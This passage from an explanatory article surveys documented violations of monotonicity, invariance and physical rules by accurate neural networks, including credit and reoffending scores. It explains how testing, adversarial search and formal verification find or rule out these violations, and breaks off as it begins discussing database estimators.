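# When accurate neural networks break simple rules: documented violations of monotonicity, invariance and physical law, and how they are found

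## What counts as a violation, and the ways to look for one

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. A training algorithm repeatedly runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. The developers then measure accuracy on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that they did not use for training. Researchers have built networks this way to score loan applicants, warn when hospital patients are deteriorating, sort photographs of moles and forecast the weather, and many of these networks do very well on held-out data.

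Networks with good scores of this kind have still broken rules that their users take for granted, including monotonicity, invariance and physical consistency. A loan officer assumes that one more missed payment never improves an applicant's credit score. This is a monotonicity rule, which means that when one input rises and the others stay fixed, the output never moves in the forbidden direction. A dermatologist assumes that turning a photograph upside down doesn't change the diagnosis, which is an invariance rule. An engineer assumes that a simulated pendulum with friction doesn't gain energy, which is a rule of physical consistency, or agreement with laws such as conservation of mass and energy.

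The vocabulary for such failures comes from software engineering. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) applied it to deep learning in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a post from the AI company DeepMind. They defined a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification, so a learned model can have bugs just as a hand-written program can. They objected that the usual practice of training on one data set and testing on another reveals only average-case performance. They proposed a single programme with three parts: search efficiently for violations, train networks that satisfy their specifications, and prove that no violation exists. Some of these ideas were already being discussed. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Seshia, Desai and colleagues with an early version from May 2018, catalogued the rules that researchers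 had been writing down for networks.

### Writing a rule down

A specification, or rule, is a stated relation between a model's inputs and outputs that must hold for every input in a given set. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, write it as

F(x, f(x)) ≤ 0 for every x in S.

Here f is the network, x is an input, S is the set of inputs that the rule covers, and F is a formula that turns an input and its output into a single number. If F is positive for some x in S, the network violates the rule, and that x is a counterexample. For the rule "the output never exceeds 2.5", F is f(x) − 2.5. For the rule that a pendulum with friction cannot gain energy, x is the current state, f(x) is the predicted next state, and F is the energy of f(x) minus the energy of x. For a law of exact equality, such as conservation of total mass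 M, F is |M(f(x)) − M(x)| − ε, where ε is a small allowance for rounding.

The rule must hold for every x in S, even though almost none of these inputs will ever appear in a data set. S might contain all images whose pixels differ by at most a small amount from one photograph, or all combinations of speed and distance that two aircraft can have.

Many everyday rules compare several inputs. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use a form that handles these: if a relation P holds among the inputs, then a relation Q must hold among the outputs. Seshia and colleagues also let Q mention the inputs, which conservation laws need. The rules in question then look like this:

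| Rule | P, the condition on the inputs | Q, what must then hold |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | x₂ equals x₁ except that one chosen entry is larger | f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂) |
| Invariance | x₂ is x₁ after a change that does not matter, such as a rotation | f(x₁) = f(x₂) |
| Required response | x₂ is x₁ after a change that does matter | f(x₁) and f(x₂) differ by at least a stated amount |
| Additivity | x₁ and x₂ describe two separate parts that together make up x₃ | f(x₁) + f(x₂) = f(x₃) |
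| Conservation | x is a possible state of the physical system | M(f(x)) = M(x) |

A breach of the required-response rule is a missing response: the output stays put, or nearly so, when it ought to move.

The P-and-Q form is convenient but adds no new logic, because monotonicity also fits the notation of Qin and colleagues. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are joined into one long input, the network runs on each half, F is f(x₁) − f(x₂), and S is the set of all pairs that satisfy P. The evidence needed is different, however. One run of the network can expose an output above 2.5, but exposing a breach of monotonicity requires comparing two runs. Computer scientists call rules of this kind hyperproperties. Seshia and colleagues note that monotonicity and invariance belong to an easy class of hyperproperties, which in theory is not much harder to test or verify than ordinary rules. But the standard language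 for giving such problems to verification software could not express several runs of one network until its second version, which *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) defines.

If a P-and-Q rule holds for the true values, a network that breaks it has given at least one wrong answer, even when nobody knows the right answers. The breach alone is not enough to identify which answer is wrong. Fluri and colleagues use this reasoning to test chess engines and language-model forecasters, whose individual answers are hard for people to check. The reasoning fails if the rule is not true of the world. Seshia and colleagues give the example of two loan applicants who differ only in income, where one might expect the richer to get the loan if the poorer does. But a subsidised loan with an income ceiling would properly break that rule, so a violation there would not be an error.

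Some tasks have no complete formal specification. Nobody has a formula over pixels for "this picture contains a pedestrian", and Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to write one for a task that mimics human perception. We can still state partial rules. For example, we can require a car detector to give the same answer when the car moves to the left of the frame, without defining a car.

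### A small network that fits its data and still falls

A network with one input and three internal units is enough to show how a violation hides. Its building block is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network is

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) + 2·ReLU(x − 3).

Suppose the training data are the five points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (4, 2) and (5, 3), and users expect the output never to fall as x rises. The network reproduces all five points exactly, so its training error is zero. Between x = 2 and x = 3, however, the second unit is on and the third is not, so the slope is 1 − 2 = −1. The output falls from 2 to 1, then rises back to 2 at x = 4. No training point lies between x = 2 and x = 4, so the drop does not affect the training error.

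Held-out data may not help much in finding a violation. Suppose the true relation stays flat at 2 between x = 2 and x = 4, and one held-out example in a hundred comes from that stretch, evenly spread over it. The network's mean squared error is then 0.01 × 1/3, or about 0.003, for a quantity that ranges from 0 to 3. Most people would call that an excellent fit. A held-out set a thousand times larger, from the same source, would only estimate the same figure more precisely, because accuracy is an average that weights each region by how often the data land in it, while the rule applies equally to rare and common inputs.

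Accuracy also compares each output with its own label and never with another output. One could of course take the held-out records and compare them in pairs, but in a real data set with dozens of entries per record, two patients or two borrowers who differ in exactly one entry are rare. The pairs that a monotonicity rule is about mostly have to be made up. (Why training lets the weights settle on such a function in the first place is a question for the end, after the cases.)

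### Testing

The check that takes the least computation is to compare the outputs at each pair of training inputs. The outputs at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5 are 0, 1, 2, 2 and 3. All ten pairs are in order, so the check misses the fall. A denser grid, with a point at every whole number, adds x = 3, where the output is 1, and finds that the pair (2, 3) breaks the rule.

A grid can miss a dip that fits between its points, whatever the spacing. If the network's two bends had been at 2.1 and 2.2, a grid with steps of 0.5 would have shown only rising outputs. The number of points to check also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A hundred values for each of five inputs makes ten billion combinations, and a photograph has thousands of inputs.

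Metamorphic testing is a more efficient way to choose test inputs. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the two outputs are related as expected, without needing to know the right answer for either. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed the method for ordinary software in 1998, in a technical report reissued as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). They suggested reusing test cases that had found no error as starting points for new tests aimed at the errors they missed. They warned that the method generally needs knowledge of the problem domain, because someone has to know how each change should affect the output.

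Adding 1 to each of the small network's five training inputs reveals that the output falls between 2 and 3, while the other four steps pass. Adding 2 instead reveals no fall, because the outputs go from 0 to 2, from 1 to 1, from 2 to 2, and so on, never downwards. The same holds for every x from zero up, since f(x + 2) is always at least as large as f(x). A tester who always adds 2 would therefore record only passes, however many of these inputs he tried.

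Random tests can put a statistical limit on how often a network fails. If a thousand independent random inputs all pass, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.3% of inputs from the same source would fail. That is enough for some uses, but the limit doesn't apply to inputs from a different source. Kohli and colleagues also point out that even very small failure probabilities are unacceptable where a single mistake has large consequences.

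### Searching for a counterexample

Falsification, also known as adversarial search, uses an optimiser to search the set S for inputs that make F as large as possible. The search ends when F is positive, because that input is a counterexample. Qin and colleagues describe the common version, projected gradient search, which calculates the direction in which F grows and moves the input a little that way. If the move takes the input outside S, the method returns it to the nearest point inside.

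A quicker way to test a monotonicity rule is to check the slope, which a computer can calculate at any input. The small network's slope is −1 across one fifth of the range from 0 to 5, so each random check has a one-in-five chance of landing where the output falls. Ten checks all miss that region about 11% of the time.

The general method works on pairs of inputs. For example, a search can start at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4, where F = f(x₁) − f(x₂) = −1, and move each input in steps of 0.5. Moving x₁ up raises f(x₁), and moving x₂ down lowers f(x₂), so both moves increase F. The first step gives the pair (1.5, 3.5) with F = 0, and the second gives (2, 3) with F = 1, the largest violation for this function.

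The search can fail from a different starting point. From the pair (0.5, 1), the same step leads to (1, 0.5), which is in the wrong order, so the projection moves both inputs to their midpoint, 0.75. F is now 0. The next step pushes the inputs apart in the same way, the projection returns them to 0.75, and the search stays stuck there without finding a violation. The usual remedy is to restart from many random points, which helps but doesn't guarantee that the search will find a violation.

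The same thing happens in networks of realistic size. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a small image classifier is tested on a handwritten eight. The rule was that changing each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, must not change the classification. A gradient search with 200 steps and 10 random restarts found no image that the network misclassified, which on its own would have suggested that the network was robust on this image. An exhaustive search within the same limits found an image that the network classified as a two.

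Adversarial search, which uses an optimiser to look for failures, finds far more of them than random sampling does. Kohli and colleagues report on agents that had learned to navigate three-dimensional mazes and matched human performance on average. Random sampling almost never produced a maze on which the agents were likely to fail. Adversarial search did, and the agents kept failing even after the researchers simplified these mazes by removing many of the walls. Within minutes, the search found failures of learned agents that random sampling would have taken days to find, or might never have found.

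### Proving that there is none

Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that S contains no counterexample. Since S is usually infinite, the proof has to cover whole regions of inputs at once instead of checking them one at a time.

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to do this. It sends intervals through the network instead of single numbers, and computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value. A layer with weight matrix W and offsets b turns intervals with centres μ and half-widths r into intervals with centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU maps the two ends of each interval separately. Gowal and colleagues report that the whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

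Take the rule "the output is at most 2.5" for inputs from 2 to 3. The rule is true, since the output there runs from 2 down to 1. For the whole interval, ReLU(x) lies between 2 and 3, ReLU(x − 2) between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 3) is 0. The output adds the first of these and subtracts twice the second, so its lowest conceivable value is 2 − 2 = 0 and its highest is 3 − 0 = 3. A bound of 3 does not prove that the output stays below 2.5. Cutting the interval in half at 2.5 and repeating the calculation gives the lower two rows:

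| Inputs | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 2) | ReLU(x − 3) | Computed output range | True output range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] | [2, 3] | [0, 1] | 0 | [0, 3] | [1, 2] |
| [2, 2.5] | [2, 2.5] | [0, 0.5] | 0 | [1, 2.5] | [1.5, 2] |
| [2.5, 3] | [2.5, 3] | [0.5, 1] | 0 | [0.5, 2] | [1, 1.5] |

The output cannot exceed 2.5 on either half, and the two halves cover every input from 2 to 3, so a few additions are enough to prove the rule for infinitely many inputs.

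The bound of 3 was loose because the calculation lets the units vary independently. An output of 3 would need both ReLU(x) = 3, which happens only at x = 3, and ReLU(x − 2) = 0, which happens only at x = 2. Cutting the interval into smaller pieces reduces this slack but doesn't always remove it. For example, the output here is never more than 2, but the piece that starts at 2 and has width h gets the bound 2 + h, so no finite number of equal cuts can prove it. Carrying formulas in x through the network instead of plain numbers gives the exact range here, because between 2 and 3 the network is the straight line 4 − x, whose range is [1, 2]. Modern tools do something similar even when a unit switches on partway through an interval, by enclosing the bend between straight lines (a convex relaxation, which comes up again with the learned simulators).

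A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false rule. Interval bound propagation is sound because the range it computes always contains the true one. On its own it is also incomplete, meaning it may end without an answer. With the range [0, 3], it returns "unknown" for both the true rule "at most 2.5" and the false rule "at most 1.5". A complete verifier always ends with a proof or a counterexample. We can build one by hand for the small network, which consists of three straight lines between 0 and 5, by checking the slope of each line to decide whether the network is monotonic. The line from 3 to 5 rises, so the rule holds for all pairs in that stretch, but the line from 2 to 3 falls, so the rule fails for the whole range. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Exact solvers, such as those that researchers first tried on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, avoid visiting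 most of these patterns, but in the worst case they can still take too long to be practical.

Finding no violation in a sample of inputs does not prove that none exists. At inputs 2.2, 2.5 and 2.8, the small network's outputs run from 1.2 to 1.8, but concluding that the output never exceeds 1.9 would be unsound, since f(2) = 2. A tool named SobolBox works roughly this way, with much better sampling and an added optimiser, and its developer states that its "no violation" verdicts are high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox was one of 13 entries in the annual contest of verification tools described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

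The contest shows roughly what proof can do at present. The best tools combine bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, the repeated splitting that worked above, applied to inputs or to the on-off states of units. Three tools resolved all 186 questions in a long-standing set about aircraft networks. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that runs one gradient search and then tries to prove the rule without any splitting, resolved 92. Larger image networks remain difficult, and even a complete method can run out of time before it reaches an answer. In a separate trial with six image classifiers whose training was meant to make robustness provable, α,β-CROWN, which later won the contest, left 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

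Training can make the proofs easier. Gowal and colleagues added the interval bounds to the training objective, and training adjusted the weights until the loose bounds became tight. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this lowered the verified error rate (the share of test images not proven to be classified correctly) from a previous best of 3.67% to 2.23% for pixel changes of up to 0.1.

The contest also includes rules over pairs of inputs. One set, about networks used in databases and video streaming, includes questions about whether the larger of two inputs always gets the larger output. The second version of the standard language, new in 2026, lets people write questions directly about several runs of one network. Fifty questions written only in that version concerned monotonicity in aircraft networks, and four tools found a counterexample to every one. The organisers had not yet received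 a description of these questions when they wrote their report, so it would be rash to read the result as a finding about aircraft safety. It does show that several tools can already work with questions in the new form.

### One counterexample against any number of passes

The values f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 1 are enough to show that the small network breaks its rule, even if the search that found them was unsound or lucky. Passed tests, however many, do not prove that the network obeys the rule. The tester who always adds 2, for example, never compares f(2) with f(3). The contest's rules reflect this asymmetry: when two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation, because it can supply an input that anybody can run.

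Because computers round numbers, an output on the boundary may break the rule on one machine and satisfy it on another. The 2026 contest therefore required a counterexample's input to satisfy the stated conditions exactly, and the organisers recomputed every output in one fixed software environment. If the output broke the rule only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool that reported it still got its points, but the organisers did not count the case against a rival tool that claimed to have proved the rule held.

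A claimed proof that no counterexample exists is harder to check, because the user usually gets only the verdict of a complicated program, and such programs have bugs. The contest awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Its questions include some with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers still recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported results for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. They eventually want tools to provide a checkable proof with every such claim.

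## Credit and reoffending scores that move the wrong way

A lender expects an applicant's credit score not to fall if their income goes up and nothing else in the file changes. A court likewise expects the predicted risk of reoffending not to fall if a defendant's file lists one more prior conviction. Both expectations are monotonicity rules. The forbidden direction depends on what the output means, so higher income must not lower a credit score or raise a predicted probability of default.

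### How often ordinary training breaks such rules

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, trained ordinary ReLU networks on four public data sets. For every record, they then used a solver to check whether any lower value of the monotone input gives a higher output, or any higher value a lower one, with the other inputs fixed. The check is reversed where the output should fall as the input rises. The solver is complete, so the check covers every value in the input's range. The table gives the share of test records with a violation.

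| Data set and predicted quantity | Input | Test records with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG, fuel economy | Weight | 6.4% |
| Auto MPG, fuel economy | Engine displacement | 53.0% |
| Boston Housing, house price | Number of rooms | 7.9% |
| Boston Housing, house price | Crime rate | 16.5% |
| Heart Disease, presence of disease | Resting blood pressure | 74.9% |
| Heart Disease, presence of disease | Cholesterol | 88.0% |
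| Adult, income level | Capital gains and weekly hours | 1.4% for one, 19.6% for the other |

One pair of labels in the paper's Adult results is probably swapped, because the percentage is higher for weekly hours but the count is higher for capital gains (1,903 test records, against 84 for weekly hours).

These shares need careful interpretation. A record counts toward them however small the wrong-way difference is, and the solver may use values that the person or car would never have. The heart-disease test sets also held only about 60 patients each. Still, measuring accuracy doesn't reveal the violations. The Adult network was right 84% of the time both before and after a correction, described below, that removed every violation.

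In *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, Sharma and Wehrheim (2020) applied nine learning algorithms to ten public data sets, which gave 90 models. They found violations of monotonicity in 8 of the 10 neural networks. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, also violated monotonicity on 8 of the 10 data sets. The output of a two-class logistic regression can only rise or only fall as a given input increases, so a violation means that training gave that input a coefficient with the wrong sign. This can happen when two inputs carry overlapping information.

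A network can also break a rule because the rule itself is doubtful. Sharma and Wehrheim chose the monotone inputs partly from their own assumptions about each domain, and for the Adult dataset they included age, although incomes often fall in old age. The hospital data discussed later include clearer cases of false rules. Neither paper tested an ordinarily trained network on loan applications, so the figures show that violations are common in this general kind of table, but they don't show how common violations are at lenders.

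### Testing a score from the outside

The solver that Sivaraman and colleagues used needs the network's weights. Sharma and Wehrheim designed their test for auditors who can only submit records and read the scores. The test trains a readable substitute to imitate the model, finds a violation in the substitute, and checks it on the real model.

They illustrate the idea with five bank customers, described by income in thousands of dollars, number of children and length of current contract. Among these five, a longer contract never goes with a smaller loan. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, can reproduce all five decisions:

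| | Lower income | Higher income |
|---|---|---|
| Contract below 10 | No loan (income below 30) | High loan (income 30 or more) |
| Contract 10 or more | Medium loan (income below 50) | High loan (income 50 or more) |

A customer with an income of 30 and a contract of 9 gets a high loan, but a customer with the same income and a contract of 10 gets a medium loan.

The full test runs as follows.

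1. The tester submits randomly generated records, plus some training records, to the model and notes its answers. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to these answers.
2. A program translates the tree into logical formulas, one copy for each record of a pair. It adds the conditions for a violation: the monotone input is at least as large in the second record, the other inputs are equal, and the second output is lower. Z3, a solver for logical formulas, either finds values that meet all the conditions or proves that none exist. For the tree above it returns the contracts of 9 and 10.
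3. The program asks Z3 for more pairs. It forbids values that have already appeared, and it also reverses individual questions in the tree so that the new pairs follow different branches.
4. The tester runs every pair on the real model. If one of them breaks the rule there, the test ends with a genuine counterexample.
5. If none does, the substitute was wrong about the model. The tester adds the model's actual answers for these records to the data, fits the tree again and returns to step 2, up to a limit of about 1,000 test pairs.

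Every reported violation is real, because step 4 checks it on the model itself. But even if Z3 shows that the tree is monotone, the model may differ from the tree in a region the tester never sampled.

Sharma and Wehrheim compared this with two random methods. Property-based testing draws random pairs and checks the rule on each. Adaptive random testing also draws random pairs, but keeps those farthest from the pairs already chosen so that the tests spread over the input space.

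| Models tested | Solver-guided test | Adaptive random testing | Property-based testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 neural networks | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 70 other ordinary models | 58 | 52 | 38 |
| 10 models from a monotone version of LightGBM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All 90 | 68 | 58 | 42 |

The solver-guided test was also faster on every model, even with the time for fitting trees included. The first tree was good enough for 27 models. The test did worse on two data sets where the models were inaccurate and the trees imitated them poorly. There the random methods found violations in nine models that the solver-guided test missed, so the three methods together found violations in 77 of the 90 models.

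LightGBM is a library for building models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its monotone setting is supposed to prevent all violations, but two of the ten LightGBM models still had a few violating pairs. The solver-guided test found them only after refitting its substitute an average of 18 times for one model and 35 times for the other. Random testing would have missed the violations in both. Anyone who relies on a library's constraint therefore has reason to test the finished model as well.

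### A proof from the slope

Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, turned the slope check into a proof that the partial derivative for a monotone input (the slope when only that input changes) is never negative. For a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

unit i adds aᵢwᵢₗ to the slope in input l when it is on, and nothing when it is off. Write zᵢ = 1 for on and zᵢ = 0 for off. The slope is then

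∂f/∂xₗ = Σᵢ zᵢ aᵢ wᵢₗ.

Let U be the lowest value of this sum over all inputs x in the allowed range and all monotone inputs l. If U is zero or more, the network obeys the rule everywhere in that range.

The difficulty is that the switches depend on x. Liu and colleagues express the dependence with two inequalities per unit:

wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≤ uᵢzᵢ and wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≥ lᵢ(1 − zᵢ),

where uᵢ and lᵢ are the highest and lowest values that wᵢ·x + bᵢ can take. If the unit's sum is positive, the first inequality forces zᵢ to be 1, and if it is negative, the second forces zᵢ to be 0. Finding U now means minimising a linear expression under linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. This is a mixed-integer linear programme, and good commercial solvers for such problems exist.

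In the three-unit network from the previous section, the slope for x between 0 and 5 is z₁ − 2z₂ + 2z₃. To find its minimum, a solver first lets the switches take fractional values, which makes the problem easy, and gets −1.6 at x = 2, with z₁ = 0.4, z₂ = 1 and z₃ = 0. The true minimum can't be lower than that, so a result of zero or more would have completed the proof. A result of −1.6 doesn't show whether the network is monotonic, so the solver splits the problem by whether the first unit is off or on. With z₁ = 0, the only possible input is x = 0, where the slope is 0. With z₁ = 1, the minimum is −1, reached between x = 2 and x = 3 with every switch at a whole number. So U is −1, and the network is not monotonic.

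To train a network that passes, Liu and colleagues add a penalty to the usual prediction error. At each training step, they calculate the slopes at 1,024 random inputs. The penalty is the average squared size of the negative slopes, multiplied by a weight λ. After training, the solver calculates U or a lower bound on it. If the result doesn't prove the rule, they multiply λ by ten and train again.

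In an example from Liu and colleagues, the penalty alone did not make a network monotonic. The network used COMPAS data, the criminal records of 6,172 people arrested in Florida, to predict whether someone would reoffend within two years. It was a research network, not the commercial COMPAS score. Four of the 13 inputs should only ever raise the risk: prior adult convictions, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours and other convictions. After training the network with the penalty, Liu and colleagues picked one person's record and plotted the predicted risk against each of these four inputs. None of the plots showed the risk falling as the input rose. But the solver found a second record that got a higher risk score than the first, even though it had the same values on the other nine inputs and no higher value on any of the four.

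An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a person with two adult convictions and two juvenile felonies scores 5. Removing either one adult conviction or one juvenile felony lowers the score to 4, so both checks on this person pass. But removing one of each raises it to 6. For people with one juvenile felony, going from one adult conviction to two therefore lowers the score from 6 to 4, and neither plot for the original person includes that step. A reviewer who does the common sanity check of looking at one-input plots for a sample of people can miss this kind of violation in every plot. Liu and colleagues show one such case and give no rate, so it isn't known how often a penalised network fails in this way.

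Certification becomes harder as networks grow, because with several hidden layers the slope contains products of switches, and the number of whole-number variables grows with the number of paths through the network. Liu and colleagues report that solvers fail to finish within a time limit such as an hour even for three hidden layers of 20 units. They therefore divide a deep network into blocks of two layers and require each block to be monotonic. A network that passes this test is monotonic, because a chain of increasing functions is itself increasing, but a monotonic network can fail if its individual blocks are not monotonic. Checking a block with 100 units in its first layer took less than four seconds on a 48-core machine.

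### Correcting the answers instead of the network

Sivaraman and colleagues correct the network's output at prediction time without changing the network itself. For a given record, a solver searches all records with equal or lower values on the monotone inputs and identical values on the others, and the system returns the highest output the network gives for any of them. The resulting function is called the upper envelope. It is monotonic because raising a monotone input only enlarges the set of records searched, and the maximum over a larger set can't be smaller.

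For the small network, f(3) is 1, but f(2) is 2, so the upper envelope returns 2 at x = 3. It stays at 2 from x = 2 to x = 4 and still reproduces all five training points. A lower envelope, which takes the lowest output among equal or higher inputs, would return 1 at x = 2, where the training value is 2. Sivaraman and colleagues choose whichever envelope fits the training data better. With several monotone inputs, the solver has to search over all of them together, because correcting each separately can leave violations.

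The search is much easier than a full proof because one record of the pair is already known. For a network with three layers of 12 units on the Auto MPG data, the search added a few seconds to a prediction, while finding the worst violating pair anywhere in the input space took 48 minutes. A delay of a few seconds is tolerable for a mortgage application but too long for a card payment, and it grows with the size of the network.

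They also use counterexamples during training. For each training record, the solver finds the worst violations above and below it. In classification tasks these new records get the label of the original record, and in regression tasks all of them, including the original, get the average of the network's predictions. The network then trains on the enlarged data, and the cycle repeats. On average this removed 62% of the counterexamples on test data, but the results varied a good deal:

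| Data set | Monotone input | Test counterexamples before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | Displacement | 37 | 10.3 |
| Boston Housing | Crime rate | 19 | 8 |
| Heart Disease | Blood pressure | 49 | 7 |
| Heart Disease | Blood pressure and cholesterol together | 60.3 | 40.3 |
| Adult | Capital gains (as labelled) | 1,903 | 700 |
| Adult | Weekly hours (as labelled) | 84 | 0 |

Some counts are fractions because most are averages over three splits of the data. Only one case in this table reached zero, so Sivaraman and colleagues combine the retraining with the envelope, which provides the guarantee, in a tool named COMET.

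### What the repairs cost

The older approach builds monotonicity into the network's architecture. The simplest version allows only non-negative weights. As Liu and colleagues point out, a ReLU network with this restriction is always convex, meaning its slope can grow but never shrink, so it can't represent a risk that climbs steeply over the first few convictions and then levels off. A min-max network avoids this limit by taking the maximum within each of several groups of increasing linear functions, then the minimum over the groups. A deep lattice network interpolates between entries in look-up tables, and training keeps each entry at least as large as its lower neighbours.

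| Repair | Guarantee | Reoffending (COMPAS) accuracy | Loan-default accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights | By construction | 67.3% | 65.1% |
| Min-max network | By construction | 67.8% | 64.9% |
| Deep lattice network | By construction | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| Penalty with certified retraining | Proof for every input in the range | 68.8% | 65.2% |

These figures are from Liu and colleagues, whose loan data came from a peer-to-peer lender and had 28 inputs, five of them monotone. The certified network comes first in both columns, but narrowly. On COMPAS, its lead of 0.9 points over the lattice network amounts to about 11 of the 1,235 people in the test set. The comparison doesn't include an unconstrained network, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by requiring monotonicity.

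Sivaraman and colleagues compared an ordinary network with several monotone alternatives. On Adult, the ordinary network, its envelope and COMET all reached 84% accuracy, lattice networks 84% to 85%, and min-max networks only 73% to 77%. On Auto MPG, with weight as the monotone input, the mean squared error was 9.3 for the ordinary network, 8.9 for COMET and 16.8 for the lattice network. Enforcing monotonicity with COMET did not reduce accuracy on either dataset, and may even have helped by making the network less likely to fit noise. The more rigid architectures sometimes did much worse, as min-max networks did on Adult and the lattice network did on Auto MPG. Reducing violations did not always improve accuracy either. When the researchers selected the retrained network with the fewest counterexamples, rather than the lowest training error, its envelope had a higher error than that of the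 original network.

*Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) describes boosted trees with monotone constraints as the de facto standard in credit modelling. The loss of accuracy from the constraints is better documented for these models. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) compared constrained and unconstrained boosted trees on five credit data sets, from 1,000 records to over a million. He measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The constraints typically lowered AUC by less than 0.2% on large data sets, and by 2% to 3% on smaller ones where they covered many inputs.

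### Tabular foundation models

A newer type of network, the tabular foundation model, may change this. It is trained in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them synthetic. Given a user's table of labelled records and a new record, it predicts the new record's label without being trained on that table. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by that model's developers, states that such models have overtaken boosted trees on small and medium-sized standard benchmarks, and it lists credit scoring among the uses of tabular prediction. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) gives TabPFN-3's limit as a million rows, up from 1,000 for the first version, which is enough for sizeable loan portfolios.

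Published monotonicity tests of these models are hard to find, and the closest evidence concerns another kind of rule. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) checks two conditions that any coherent set of probabilities must satisfy. One is that a directly predicted probability must equal the one obtained by averaging the model's conditional predictions. Every model in the study violated both conditions. Since the true probabilities satisfy them, each violation also sets a minimum on the model's error. The study shows that models in this family can do well on benchmarks and still break rules of probability, but it doesn't show that a higher income would lower a credit score from TabPFN-3.

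The repairs above are also poorly suited to these models. A lender who doesn't train the model can't add a penalty during training, and the proof of Liu and colleagues covers plain networks of moderate size. The black-box test of Sharma and Wehrheim would still work, because it uses only predictions. But the predictions depend on the table of labelled records that the lender supplies, so a model that passes with last year's table could still fail with this year's.

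### Reasons for a refusal

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender who refuses credit to give the applicant an adverse-action notice, which must either state specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. A reason such as "income too low" implies that a higher income would have helped, which may not be true if the credit score is non-monotone.

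Suppose the small network were a credit score, with x as income and 1.8 as the pass mark. An applicant with x = 1.5 scores 1.5, and the lender refuses her because her income is too low. She finds better-paid work, returns with x = 2.6 and scores 1.4, although she would have passed with x = 2. For an applicant at x = 2.5, who also scores 1.5, two ordinary ways of deriving a reason for refusal contradict each other. Comparing the applicant with a successful one at x = 5, who scores 3, gives "income too low", but the negative slope at 2.5 gives "income too high". A monotone score rules out this contradiction, and *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) likewise argues that monotonicity keeps adverse-action reasoning coherent. It adds that a monotone score can still be unfair, because monotonicity fixes the direction of each effect but not the error rates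 for different groups.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has withdrawn some of its guidance on such notices. According to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, a 2022 circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms stated that lenders who use artificial intelligence remain bound by the notice requirement. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew this circular on May 12, 2025, along with a later one about the sample forms for these notices. The withdrawal did not change the underlying law. In April 2026 the CFPB also amended Regulation B, effective July 21. The core changes listed in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concern discrimination claims, statements that discourage applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes, not the reasons for a refusal.

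Supervisors and states are also adding requirements. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. A Colorado law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 goes further. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data behind an AI refusal and give them a way to correct mistakes. If the score is non-monotone, correcting a mistake in the applicant's favour could hurt the applicant. Someone who proves that a missed payment never happened could end up with a lower score once the record is corrected.

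## Database estimators that break monotonicity and addition

Database software has to choose how to run a query before counting the rows that match. Suppose a shop keeps a million orders in a table, with an index that lists them by price. Looking up each matching order through the index is quick if there are only ten, but if half the table matches, it is quicker to read the whole table. The query optimiser, which makes this choice, therefore first estimates the number of matching rows, a step called cardinality estimation. A bad estimate doesn't change the answer, but it can make the query orders of magnitude slower.

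Traditional estimators work from small summaries, such as a sample of rows or a histogram of each column. When they combine columns, they usually assume the columns are independent, which is wrong if, for example, expensive orders come mostly from business customers. Learned estimators try to capture such links. Some train on past queries and their true row counts, and others learn the joint distribution of the columns directly from the table.

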